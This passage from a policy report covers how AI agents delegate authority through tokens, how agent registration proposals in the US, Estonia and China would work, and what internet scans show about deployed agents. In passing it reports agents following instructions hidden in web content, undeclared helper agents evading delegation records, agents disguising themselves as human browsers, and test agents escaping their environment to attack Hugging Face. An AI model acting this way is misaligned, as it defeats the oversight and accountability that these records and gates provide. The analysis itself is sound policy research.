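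Narrowing each token doesn't cap total spending. Suppose the trip agent obtains one token for the €380 flight and another for a €600 hotel. Each is within the €900 limit, but together they allow €980. Either the provider has to keep a running total as it issues tokens, or the bank has to keep one as it pays.

### What the protocols leave open

Current protocols supply only parts of this process. Under A2A 1.0, an agent can pause a task to ask for authority it lacks. If the hotel raised its price and the trip now cost €940, the payment agent could pause its task, the trip agent could then pause its own, and the request would reach the traveller. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification doesn't define what the traveller's answer covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity software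 for agents, so it has an interest in filling this gap, but the specification's text supports its reading.

A2A messages also have no field for the action the caller wants. A call to an MCP tool includes the tool's name, which a gate can compare with a list of permitted tools. An A2A message might contain only a sentence such as "Find the traveller a better hotel", and the receiving agent has to work out what that involves. AGNTCY proposes that the caller declare the actions it wants and the resources they would affect. The declaration could only reduce the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise an agent could gain authority by declaring it. Nobody had registered an extension for this by August 2026. AGNTCY also published a sample token with a task number, an expiry time and the names of two agents, but its service doesn't yet issue such tokens.

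South and colleagues suggest translating users' plain-language instructions into structured rules that people can inspect. That would give a gate rules to check against, provided the translation was right. A wrong translation might turn a traveller's request for "somewhere central" into a list of postcodes they would never have chosen.

Registration becomes a problem when agents call agents at other companies. Under the usual OAuth arrangement, a company registers its agent with each partner in advance and exchanges a secret. If each of the trip's four operators had one agent that called the other three, they would need 12 registrations. A draft internet standard would instead let each operator publish its agent's details and public key at a web address, for partners to fetch when needed. MCP's July 2026 rules already recommend this for partners with no previous registration. A partner can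 then verify that the agent belongs to whoever controls the address, but the address may not lead to a company with staff and assets.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started from the same existing standards. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking how organisations should identify agents, limit their authority and keep records that link actions to the people behind them. The paper only proposes a project to demonstrate possible answers, so it sets no requirements for anyone who runs an agent.

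### What a valid signature proves

If the bank's checks succeed, it knows that the identity provider issued the token, that nobody has changed it and that the agent presenting it has the right key. If the bank trusts the provider, it can also accept that the traveller authorised a payment of up to €380. In most such systems the provider, not the traveller, signs the token, so the proof is only as reliable as the provider's login and approval screen. Someone who stole the traveller's password could obtain a valid token.

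When every company cooperates, this partly answers the objection in *AI Identity* that no protocol can prove who authorised an action at the third or fourth step. Each exchange can add another agent to the record, and the provider can sign the result. Companies still have to agree on a format and be willing to use it, which are practical obstacles, though they may prove stubborn.

The signature doesn't show that the agent behaves well. The payment agent could stay within every limit in its token and still buy a ticket for the wrong date, or follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in the flight details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates tying an agent to a legal identity from certifying how it behaves. A bank might want both before allowing a large payment.

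Undeclared helpers are a harder problem. The payment agent could send the traveller's details to another company's model, ask for advice, then make the payment with its own key. The token would list the trip agent and the payment agent, every signature would be valid, and the bank would have no sign that a third agent took part. A better token format can't fix this, because a signed message doesn't show how its sender produced it. This supports part of the stronger claim about registries and gates, namely that credentials can follow only the delegations that agents declare. Credentials still limit the damage, since the helper can't spend the traveller's money without the payment agent's cooperation or its key, and the payment agent's operator remains answerable for the payment.

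### Cancelling authority along a chain

Suppose the traveller cancels the trip at 14:00. A bank that checks only the signature and expiry time of the payment agent's token will accept it until it expires at 14:15, because cancelling the grant doesn't alter a token already issued. The bank could refuse at once if it asked the identity provider before every payment. Shorter token lifetimes also reduce the risk, but agents then have to renew their tokens constantly, which makes the provider a single point of failure and lets it see when each agent is active.

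The delay before a cancellation takes effect can build up along the chain. Suppose every token lasts five minutes and issuers don't check for cancellations when they exchange an old token for a new one. If the first agent receives its token just before the traveller cancels, and each of the first three agents exchanges its token just before it expires, the fourth token could still work almost 20 minutes after the cancellation. If no token can outlast the one it came from, the delay stays below five minutes. Where several companies issue tokens, they all have to apply that rule.

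AGNTCY's current service instead checks an administrator's rules whenever an agent calls a tool, so a change can take effect at the next call without waiting for a token to expire. This works well when one organisation sets the rules and controls the tools, but an administrator at the trip company does not control the hotel's systems.

If the traveller approves a new spending limit and the replacement credential passes back through the chain, every agent on the way may be able to read it. The A2A specification therefore recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that requested them. If companies pass credentials along the chain instead, it recommends making them usable only by the requesting agent and encrypting any sensitive contents.

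Revocation also does not reverse a payment that has already gone through. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "rollbacks", which would let people undo some of an agent's actions. Rollbacks would work much better for a refundable ticket than for a leaked passport number.

### When a link drops the record

The bank has a strong reason to ask for credentials, but the hotel research involves less money and probably looser checks. Suppose the research agent receives a token that records the traveller's grant of authority and the trip agent's part in it. Its hotel sub-agent then logs in to a booking service with the research company's ordinary account. The login is valid and belongs to a real customer, but the booking service has no record of the traveller or the trip agent.

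The booking service can't tell a direct customer from the end of a longer chain, because an employee of the research company arranging a business trip could use the same account. Caller authentication in telephony has a similar weakness when a call passes through older equipment. The draft standards start with the easier part of the problem, which is tracking calls within a single trust domain, such as one company's systems. One draft, for "transaction tokens", would preserve a fixed record of those calls. Work on sharing authorisation between companies is still under way.

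The booking service could require a token that leads back to a traveller's grant. The research company couldn't forge one without the identity provider's key, so a sub-agent that dropped the record would fail to make the booking. This would give operators a reason to preserve the chain. The requirement would also turn away customers whose software couldn't produce such a token, and they might go to a competitor with looser rules. A service is more likely to risk losing those customers over a large payment than over a hotel search.

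Without such a rule, the missing link may exist only in the research company's logs. An investigator could still reconnect the two halves if the company had recorded which incoming token led to which booking and had kept the log, but the investigator would have to know to ask for it.

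## What the agent registration bills of 2026 would require

A law could require operators to keep such logs and identify themselves to officials. In 2026 a US senator proposed a register of companies that provide AI agents, and the Estonian government proposed one that would link a person to one agent. China has kept a registry of the algorithms behind public services since 2022. None of the three would list every agent in a delegation chain, but the American bill would also regulate delegation directly, whether or not the next agent's provider is registered.

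### A register of companies, not agents

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which is mainly meant to let people bring an agent of their choice to large online platforms. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who wants an independent agent to manage her purchases. Amazon would have to admit that agent on fair terms. If she chose Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to put her interests ahead of the company's. Goodman compares the duty to admit outside agents to a 1968 decision that let Americans attach their own devices to the telephone network.

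The draft calls such software a custodial user agent, meaning an agent "expressly authorized by a user to interact with a large online platform provider". The interaction must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. The platform definition covers shopping, social media, personal finance and AI services, so a popular chatbot might have to give other companies' agents access. A big travel site could meet the 50-million threshold, but a hotel's own website would not.

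A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before any of its agents used the special interface that platforms would have to offer. A provider is anyone who operates or offers such an agent, including a person who runs one only for themselves. Someone using an open-weight model at home would therefore have to register before connecting it to a large platform.

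The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't specify whether agents have to wait for the result. If they don't, an agent could manage people's accounts for almost six months before anyone independent looked at it. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office justifies registration as protection against malicious apps like the quiz that Cambridge Analytica used to collect Facebook users' data. Self-attestation seems a weak defence against an app like that, since a dishonest developer can make a false declaration.

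Certification would offer more evidence, because the certification bodies would publish standards and reassess agents periodically. A certified agent would be presumed to comply, though the FTC could rebut that presumption. No single provider or platform could own a certification body or supply most of its revenue, but the industry as a whole could supply all of it.

Warner's office describes the result as a registry of trusted agents, but the draft requires providers to register. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* likewise describes a list of companies that sell agent software. One entry could therefore cover thousands of running agents, which avoids most of the problem of scale that makes a list of individual agents impractical. However, the FTC could deregister a provider because one of its agents broke the rules, and all of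 the provider's other agents would then lose their guaranteed access too.

Goodman singles out registration as a provision that may require more independence than the FTC has, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). An agency that decides which companies can reach the largest platforms could use that power to reward or punish them. The draft lets providers appeal to the FTC when a platform turns them away, but this is little help to a provider whose dispute is with the FTC.

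Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The US Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. The introduced version has 25 pages, like the draft, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same registration and deregistration system in it. This suggests little changed, but a matching page count is weak evidence about any one clause, and the firm's summary doesn't mention the delegation clause.

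### Passing authority to another agent

Section 3(g)(1)(F) of the June draft forbids an agent to transfer a user's authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" unless the user gives "express, specific, and revocable authorization" and the recipient is subject to the same duties as the original agent. Those duties include protecting the user's data, following the user's directions, avoiding foreseeable harm and keeping records.

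The ban on unapproved delegation is one of those duties, so it also passes down the chain. If the trip agent authorises the payment agent to spend the traveller's money, the payment agent can't pass that authority to a third company without the traveller's approval. As written, the rule applies even at the third or fourth step of a chain, which a check on the agent at the gate doesn't reach.

Whether the permission requirement covers sub-agents that run inside one company depends on the words "operated by another entity". If they apply only to "artificial intelligence system", an agent needs the user's permission to pass authority to any other agent, including its own operator's. If they also apply to "agent", sub-agents with the same operator are exempt. American courts have read similar lists both ways. The second reading makes more sense, because it would be odd to require permission for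 a company's own agents but not for its other AI systems. But the summary from Senator Mark Warner's office omits that phrase, which would favour the stricter reading.

Exempting sub-agents with the same operator needn't leave users unprotected, because a court could treat them as parts of the registered provider's agent, and the provider would remain responsible for what they did. But a company might argue that a sub-agent isn't a custodial user agent, since the user never expressly authorised it. The final text could close that gap by making providers responsible for every agent they start.

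It is also unclear what counts as authority. The research agent on the Lisbon trip may need the traveller's dates and nationality, but not permission to sign in or spend money, so the delegation clause may not apply to it. A separate duty would still limit the traveller's data that the trip agent could share to what the service reasonably required. If the trip agent sent a passport number to the research agent just to get hotel prices, it would probably break that duty even though it had delegated no authority.

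Not every delegate would have to register. The clause extends the duties in subsection (g) to delegates, but the duty to register is in subsection (d) and applies only to agents that use a large platform's interface. A payment agent that dealt only with a small bank could therefore have the same duties as a registered agent without appearing in the register. The draft makes these duties a condition of the handoff but doesn't explain how they would bind a company outside the scheme. The trip agent's provider would probably need a contract with that company.

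The number of approvals could become a burden. On the Lisbon trip, the traveller might have to approve three handoffs, or five if the clause also covered the research agent's two sub-agents and all of them received authority. A tree of 40 agents with 40 operators could require 39 approvals. People would soon approve them without reading them. A single approval for "the agent and its partners" would be easier, but it hardly seems specific, and the draft doesn't let users waive the duties by any form of consent.

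Enforcement would also depend on each company's records. Every agent would have to record its actions in real time and show the user those records on request, unless the user had told it to delete them. That duty would not require one company's records to refer to the next company's. NIST would have 180 days to identify or develop standards for delegated credentials and auditable records, which could make it possible to link records across companies. Goodman is sceptical that the technology is ready and repeats a warning that nobody can trace bad outcomes among interacting agents to the ones responsible. The warning is too pessimistic where every company keeps good logs and uses signed credentials, but the bill would have to work for companies without good logs or signed credentials.

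### Agents that never register

An unregistered agent would be legal in itself, but its provider would break the rules by using a large platform's special interface. The FTC could then seek a penalty that counted each affected user as a separate violation. Under Warner's draft, the platform "may" refuse the agent but doesn't have to. His office's summary says that only registered agents will get access, but that would be true only if the final bill or the FTC's rules required platforms to refuse unregistered agents.

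An agent could also avoid the interface by controlling a user's browser and appearing to the platform as the user. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address such agents. Platforms could try to detect and block them under their own terms, as they can now. The register would have no effect on smaller websites, because they wouldn't have to offer an interface or check for registration.

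The definition of a custodial user agent may exclude some of the worst agents because it requires an agent to act in a transparent and documented way. Software that hides from both the user and the platform arguably doesn't meet that definition, so its provider would have no duty to register. A court might reject this argument because it rewards concealment. Defining the agent by what it does and making transparency a duty would be simpler.

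Honest providers would have a good reason to register. A platform that turned away a registered agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The platform could block the agent in the meantime, and the provider could appeal. A platform could turn away an agent for being unregistered without any of these steps. For a startup that sells a shopping agent, guaranteed access to the largest shops could be worth far more than the cost of registering, while a fraudster who can use an ordinary browser would gain much less.

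### Estonia's agent code

Estonians already use a national digital identity to sign documents and log in to public services and banks. In June 2026 the government announced that AI agents would get their own ID numbers. This would spare people from handing an agent their entire digital identity, according to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026). *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (The News International, 2026) described codes that would give an agent limited, controllable powers. The government also wanted to track decisions made by AI systems, according to *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (Aldane, 2026).

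The draft law that followed was more modest. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), a shared register would link each agent code to a person, so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. That information is useful, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do, and setting such limits would require a delegated credential.

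The government also scaled back its plan to let individuals and companies register several agents each. In the first stage, only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, and the government will assess how this works before deciding what to do next. Starting small is reasonable for a new public register, but the trial will provide little evidence about chains of agents, because a traveller who registers a trip agent can't also register the payment agent it calls, and the companies behind the other agents can't register them either.

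Officials allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticized it, according to the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous, and recommended that ministries not approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body to do so.

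Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents as reliably as a person with an Estonian ID card or an equivalent phone-based system. Knowing an agent's code, like knowing an account number, doesn't prove that you have the right to use it. If people gave broad powers to an agent with weaker protection than the ID card, an attacker could target the agent instead, which could make the whole system less secure.

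Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and wouldn't give agents identities of their own. This limits the purpose of the code but doesn't fully answer Ansper, because a service still has to know that the code it receives comes from the right agent. If the code only labels the agent and grants no access, a thief can do less damage with it, but the code also does less to achieve the June aim of giving agents limited powers instead of blanket access.

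Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a unique code (Teige, 2026, *Estonia’s Code for AI*). The code's stated purpose had grown again by then. It is meant to show whether a person or an agent took an action, and also to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a particular person (Деловые ведомости, 2026, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*). Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called it a publicity stunt. The bill needs a vote in the Riigikogu, the country's parliament, to become law.

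Registration would be optional, so people could presumably keep using unregistered agents. A bank could still accept only agents with a code. That would turn the register into a point-of-use gate, and Ansper's question about proving who holds the code would then become urgent.

### China's registry of algorithms

China's system is older and compulsory. Since March 2022, companies whose online services can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file certain algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This broad test reflects the government's interest in controlling information. A company has ten working days after launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and an assessment of its own risks. It must report significant changes within ten working days and withdraw the entry within 20 working days if the service ends.

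The regulator's first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended the duty to software that generates text, images, sound or video, and the total has since grown into the thousands. Rules in August 2023 required separate security assessments and filings for generative AI services with the same kind of public influence. By the end of 2024, 302 generative services had completed them.

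None of these three sets of rules has a category for agents. A company that offers an agent to the Chinese public may have to file because the agent generates text or recommends products, but the entry would describe the service, not each running copy. The generative AI rules exempt systems that a company uses internally and does not offer to the public. A deadline of ten working days is also less suitable for a sub-agent that exists for seconds than for a new shopping app.

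China has shown that a government can register thousands of algorithms if it registers products and has power over the companies that sell them. But the entries in China's registry don't record delegation.

### The Lisbon trip under each scheme

Suppose the trip agent and the flight agent use the traveller's account on a travel platform with more than 50 million US customers. The payment agent uses a smaller bank, and the research agent and its two sub-agents only read public web pages. The table shows which of the six agents would appear under each scheme.

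| Agent | US draft | Estonia's first stage | China's algorithm registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip agent | Its provider | Yes, if the traveller chooses to register it | Its algorithm, if the public service meets the influence test |
| Flight agent | Its provider | No | Only if its own service has to file |
| Payment agent | No, because the bank is too small | No | Only if its own service has to file |
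| Research agent | No | No | Only if its own service has to file |
| Hotel sub-agent | No | No | No separate entry |
| Entry-rules sub-agent | No | No | No separate entry |

The American register would contain two of the four companies, or only one if the flight agent booked directly with an airline below the threshold. The delegation clause would apply more widely than the register, because the payment agent receives authority to spend the traveller's money and so has to accept the same duties. Probably neither would cover the research agent or its sub-agents.

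In Estonia, the airline might learn that a machine was acting for a particular traveller, which would help if the traveller later denied making the booking. But if the flight agent had bought the wrong ticket, the code would lead back to the customer who had suffered the loss, and someone would still have to find the company that ran the agent. The other five agents would have no code unless the trip agent could share its own, in which case a service would know whose agents they were but couldn't tell them apart.

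The Chinese regulator could look up the trip agent's service and read the company's assessment of its risks. Like an American or Estonian official, the regulator would need the company's logs to find out why the agent chose a hotel across the river from the conference.

### Market access and dangerous agents

The gaps in the table matter less for the American bill's main purpose than they would for a law against dangerous agents. A customer who wants to use an independent shopping agent mostly needs the platform to admit it and the provider to treat her fairly, so she doesn't need a complete list of agents. Making the provider responsible for misuse of her data could help her even if no other provider were registered.

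*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists the AI AGENT Act under competition, safety and consumer trust. It lists a different bill, the Secure AI Development Act, under national security. That bill would require testing of the most capable models before release and a public registry of those models. The division shows that Warner expects the most serious dangers to be controlled at the developer, but it isn't evidence that such control would succeed.

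On the day Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No consumer had authorised those agents to use a large platform, so they don't meet the bill's definition of custodial user agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the bill's security and record-keeping requirements somewhat relevant, along with platforms' right to block malicious agents. Those measures could help if an attacker hijacked a shopping agent, but they wouldn't have put a developer's internal test on the register.

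Guaranteed access could also create new risks. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far it might enlarge a platform's attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. An agent with legitimate access to a customer's shopping, bank and social media accounts could do a lot of damage if an attacker took control of it through hidden instructions on a web page. The bill doesn't specify who would pay for a hijacked agent's unauthorised purchases. It would set up a group of government agencies to propose ways to prevent losses from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes.

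## What surveys and internet scans show about deployed agents

Whichever scheme a government chose, its officials would want to compare the register with the agents in use, but nobody has a census of those agents. Researchers have instead counted what is easier to find, such as well-known products, the servers that give agents tools, accounts on a social network for agents, and requests that reach websites under an agent's name. These counts cover different populations, and even some counts of the same population differ several-fold.

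### Thirty well-known products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They used AI research tools to gather 95 candidates and applied three sets of criteria. An agent had to work with little supervision, plan towards a broad goal, change things outside the chat window and handle varied tasks. It had to be popular or come from a prominent developer, for example one worth at least $1 billion. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants, five work mainly in a browser, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

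The researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent. Eight of these concerned safety, and the researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Business platforms had the largest gaps. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and only four agents had a safety report separate from the one on the underlying model. Companies may test thoroughly and publish nothing, but only four sent substantive comments when the researchers invited corrections. An official filling in a register from public documents would be left with many of the same blanks.

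Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support MCP, but only six support A2A, and all six are business platforms. This suggests that delegation between companies is still rare, which fits the finding by Reid and colleagues that agents from different companies seldom coordinate yet.

The selection criteria exclude agents that companies use only internally and agents built for a single field, and a platform counts once however many agents its customers build on it. One directory that the researchers used as a cross-check lists more than 600 products. The Index is good evidence of what large developers disclose, but it can't show how many agents exist or how they behave.

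### What it costs an agent to give its name

Only seven of the 30 agents publish a stable name and a list of network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, and sent seven browsing agents to it. Six finished their tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so Manus probably lost access because it had identified itself.

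The researchers' own software could distinguish all seven agents from each other and from 56 students by how they typed, scrolled and clicked. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button. But the researchers had trained the software on those same seven agents, and developers could make their agents move a mouse more like a person. Even when it works, this kind of detection identifies the product, not the person or company using it.

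An agent has a reason to stay anonymous, because websites refuse software more often when it identifies itself as an AI company's. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites that had served an ordinary Chrome browser, changing only the name their software gave. When the software called itself Firefox, 0.5% of the sites refused it, compared with 5.7% when it used the name of an unknown research bot and between 17.7% and 27.8% when it used the names of AI companies' software. In a smaller comparison, 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same software claimed to be Chrome.

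The researchers were using names that didn't belong to them, however, so many of these sites were blocking an impostor. When they asked Anthropic's real page-fetching software for 180 pages that had refused their imitation, it received 77% of them, and the sites blocked only 2%. A large company with published addresses therefore seems to lose little access by identifying its agents honestly, while a small developer without them seems to lose much more. Signed requests could help the small developer. The study covers only reading public pages, and sites may treat an agent that wants to log in or pay very differently.

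It also shows that Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver web pages for other sites, handled 49% of the sites but 75% of the refusals. Most refusals of software that fetches pages for users came from sites whose published instructions to bots didn't forbid it. Point-of-use gates therefore depend heavily on two companies, at least for reading web pages, and a change to those companies' default settings could affect more agents than a register would.

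Security companies publish much larger figures for agent traffic, but they often count other kinds of bots too. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, 2026) reports that "agent traffic" has passed a historic threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human. That half includes search engine crawlers and programs that collect training data. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, put agents at only about 2% of the traffic it observed, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*. DataDome, a competitor, counted 7.9 billion "AI agent" requests in January and February 2026, but the most common name in those requests was that of a Meta web crawler. TechIntelPro (2026) reports that DataDome also found 16.4 million requests that falsely used that name.

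*Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) covers a single website and counts only requests whose sender Cloudflare had verified. Nearly all verified requests from AI assistants came from ChatGPT. Claude's share was under 0.2%, and no request in Perplexity's name passed verification. These counts can't show what share of agents identify themselves, because an agent that successfully imitates a person's browser appears in the records as a person.

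### Tool servers, listed and running

Agents mostly open connections instead of waiting for them, so an internet scan can't count them directly, but it can count the MCP servers they connect to. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to open an MCP session with each of 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and 7,973 replied correctly. About 41% of those let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% required a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth, the standard on which South and colleagues would build delegated credentials.

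Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the 41% figure greatly overstates the danger. But one was a company's internal customer system, which gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

The servers that used OAuth matter more for delegation chains. The researchers could fully test 119 of them, and 81 passed the user's authority on to another service, so a tool that looks like the end of a chain often extends it. All 119 had at least one flaw in how they handled logins. These are only 5% of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, partly because many company servers refused outsiders, and those behind strict company controls may well be safer.

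In July 2026, the independent security researcher Padilla found that 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested lacked OAuth (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). This figure isn't directly comparable to the 41% without any login, because it includes servers that require a fixed key. By his measure, the figure for Zhou and colleagues' servers would be 70%. Padilla also checked 464 servers again after about 72 hours and found that 41.6% had disappeared. He blames hasty deployment, though some may only have been offline or moved to a new address. In either case, an official who updated a register weekly would have trouble keeping it current.

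A caller can have the right name for a server and still not know what the server now does. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole public MCP registry in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised to agents, 40.6% had done so silently, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same registry identity. The protocol doesn't warn software that already uses a server about such a move. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined listed projects and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned.

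| Study | What it counted | Number | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* | Valid projects in six marketplaces, 2025 | 8,401 | Unlisted servers |
| Kraishan | Servers in the public registry, August 2026 | 21,643 | Unlisted servers, and whether listed ones are running |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers found through two search engines | 7,973 | Servers on private networks or users' own computers |
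| Padilla | Live servers found through eleven sources, July 2026 | 640 | The same, and most of those that Zhou and colleagues found |

Subtracting the running servers from the listed ones wouldn't give the number of dead listings, because some listed servers are packages that run on a user's own computer, where a scan can't reach them, and some running servers were never listed. Padilla confirmed less than a tenth as many servers as Zhou and colleagues, even though his eleven sources included both of the search engines they used. The totals probably depend heavily on the choice of search terms and tests, and neither scan's total is a reliable estimate of the whole population.

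### Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts

Moltbook, a social network where about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million registered agents, is the nearest thing so far to a mass register of individual agents. The owner count comes from data the site exposed by accident. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, describes how its researchers found a key in the site's public code that opened the entire database, including a table of owners. The site did not limit how quickly someone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. It also did not check that an "agent" was an AI system, and people could post as one with a simple web request.

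Few of the accounts did anything visible. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that 38,830 accounts had posted and 18,285 had commented by 8 February 2026. Even if no account did both, that is less than 4% of 1.5 million. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the researchers excluded posts that appeared more than 1,000 times. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34.1% of messages in the first three and a half days were exact copies of popular templates, and that 93.5% of comments received no reply.

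It is harder to tell how much of this activity people prompted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to estimate this. Moltbook's agents typically wake every four hours or more, so regular posts suggest that an agent was following its schedule, while irregular ones suggest that a person stepped in. But a person can also write a script that posts regularly, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone can't settle the question.

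The database also contained the secret tokens that agents used to prove who they were. Until Moltbook fixed the flaw, within hours of Wiz's report, anyone who found the tokens could have posted as any agent on the site. A government register that stored agents' credentials as well as their names would be a similarly attractive target for attackers.

### OpenClaw on people's own machines

Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's files, email and online accounts. Each owner is also the operator, so there may be no company to register. Senator Warner's draft also covers people who run an agent only for themselves, and could therefore add many thousands of private individuals to its register.

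Estimates of how many copies of OpenClaw are exposed to the internet vary widely. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026. Censys had searched for control panels titled with two of the software's earlier names, so it would have missed any with a different title. In early February SecurityScorecard found control panels at 28,663 addresses, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its count had passed 135,000 by 12 February, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). Some of that increase probably reflects wider scanning rather than new installations.

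The gap was larger still in late March. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives Censys's count of live OpenClaw copies on 31 March as 63,070, while *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of about 500,000, about eight times as many. The Censys count seems more trustworthy because it counts machines that answered a scan that day.

All these scans miss installations that keep OpenClaw's default setting, which accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. CyberDesserts reports that exposure fell after February's security warnings, but some owners may have closed the connection and kept the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that more than 360,000 people had starred the project on GitHub by May, but starring a project is closer to bookmarking it than to installing it. The boom was fading by the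 middle of the year. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that OpenClaw's public collection of skills, which are written instructions for new tasks, nearly doubled in 91 days before the number of new listings began to fall.

### Agents that employers don't know about

The least measured agents are those that employees run without telling the people responsible for tracking them. The AI Agent Index excludes internal systems. Surveys of managers don't help much, because managers can report only the agents they know about. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, but that figure doesn't show how many agents they didn't know about. A scan finds an internal system only if someone exposes it by mistake, as happened with the customer records.

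A company might learn more about its agents from its bills, because an agent that uses a paid model generates charges even if nobody registered it. Charges to an employee's personal subscription wouldn't appear in the company's accounts, but the model's provider would have a record in both cases.

### Many agents, few models

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in the Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. HubSpot's platform for building business agents, for example, supports only OpenAI's models. A rule that changed what those three developers' models would do could therefore reach most of the 30 products, and the agents that customers build on them, without anyone having to list them. By contrast, even the low counts suggest that whoever kept a register would have to find tens of thousands of people running OpenClaw.

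Many of those people also depend on an outside supplier. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, OpenClaw agents need API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, to use language models. But a key identifies an account, which may not belong to the person running the agent. Wiz found OpenAI keys in private messages between Moltbook agents, where any recipient could have copied them. Attackers also buy resold access.

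The Index probably overstates the concentration. It covers prominent products from large companies, which are more likely than hobbyists to buy from a leading supplier. Chinese developers mostly use their own models, and five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, so rules on the three American suppliers would not reach them. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among several suppliers' models, so customers can easily switch away from a strict supplier. The Index also predates the rapid growth of OpenClaw.

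Open-weight models weaken the contrast in a different way. Training a capable one is expensive, so there may still be few developers. But once a developer has released the files, it can't close a user's account or add a new refusal to the copies people already have, and any company with suitable computers can serve the model. So even when agents rely on a few models, the ability to stop them can be spread across many companies. Open-source agent software doesn't have this effect by itself. OpenAI and Google publish the harness code for Codex and Gemini CLI but keep control of the models behind them.

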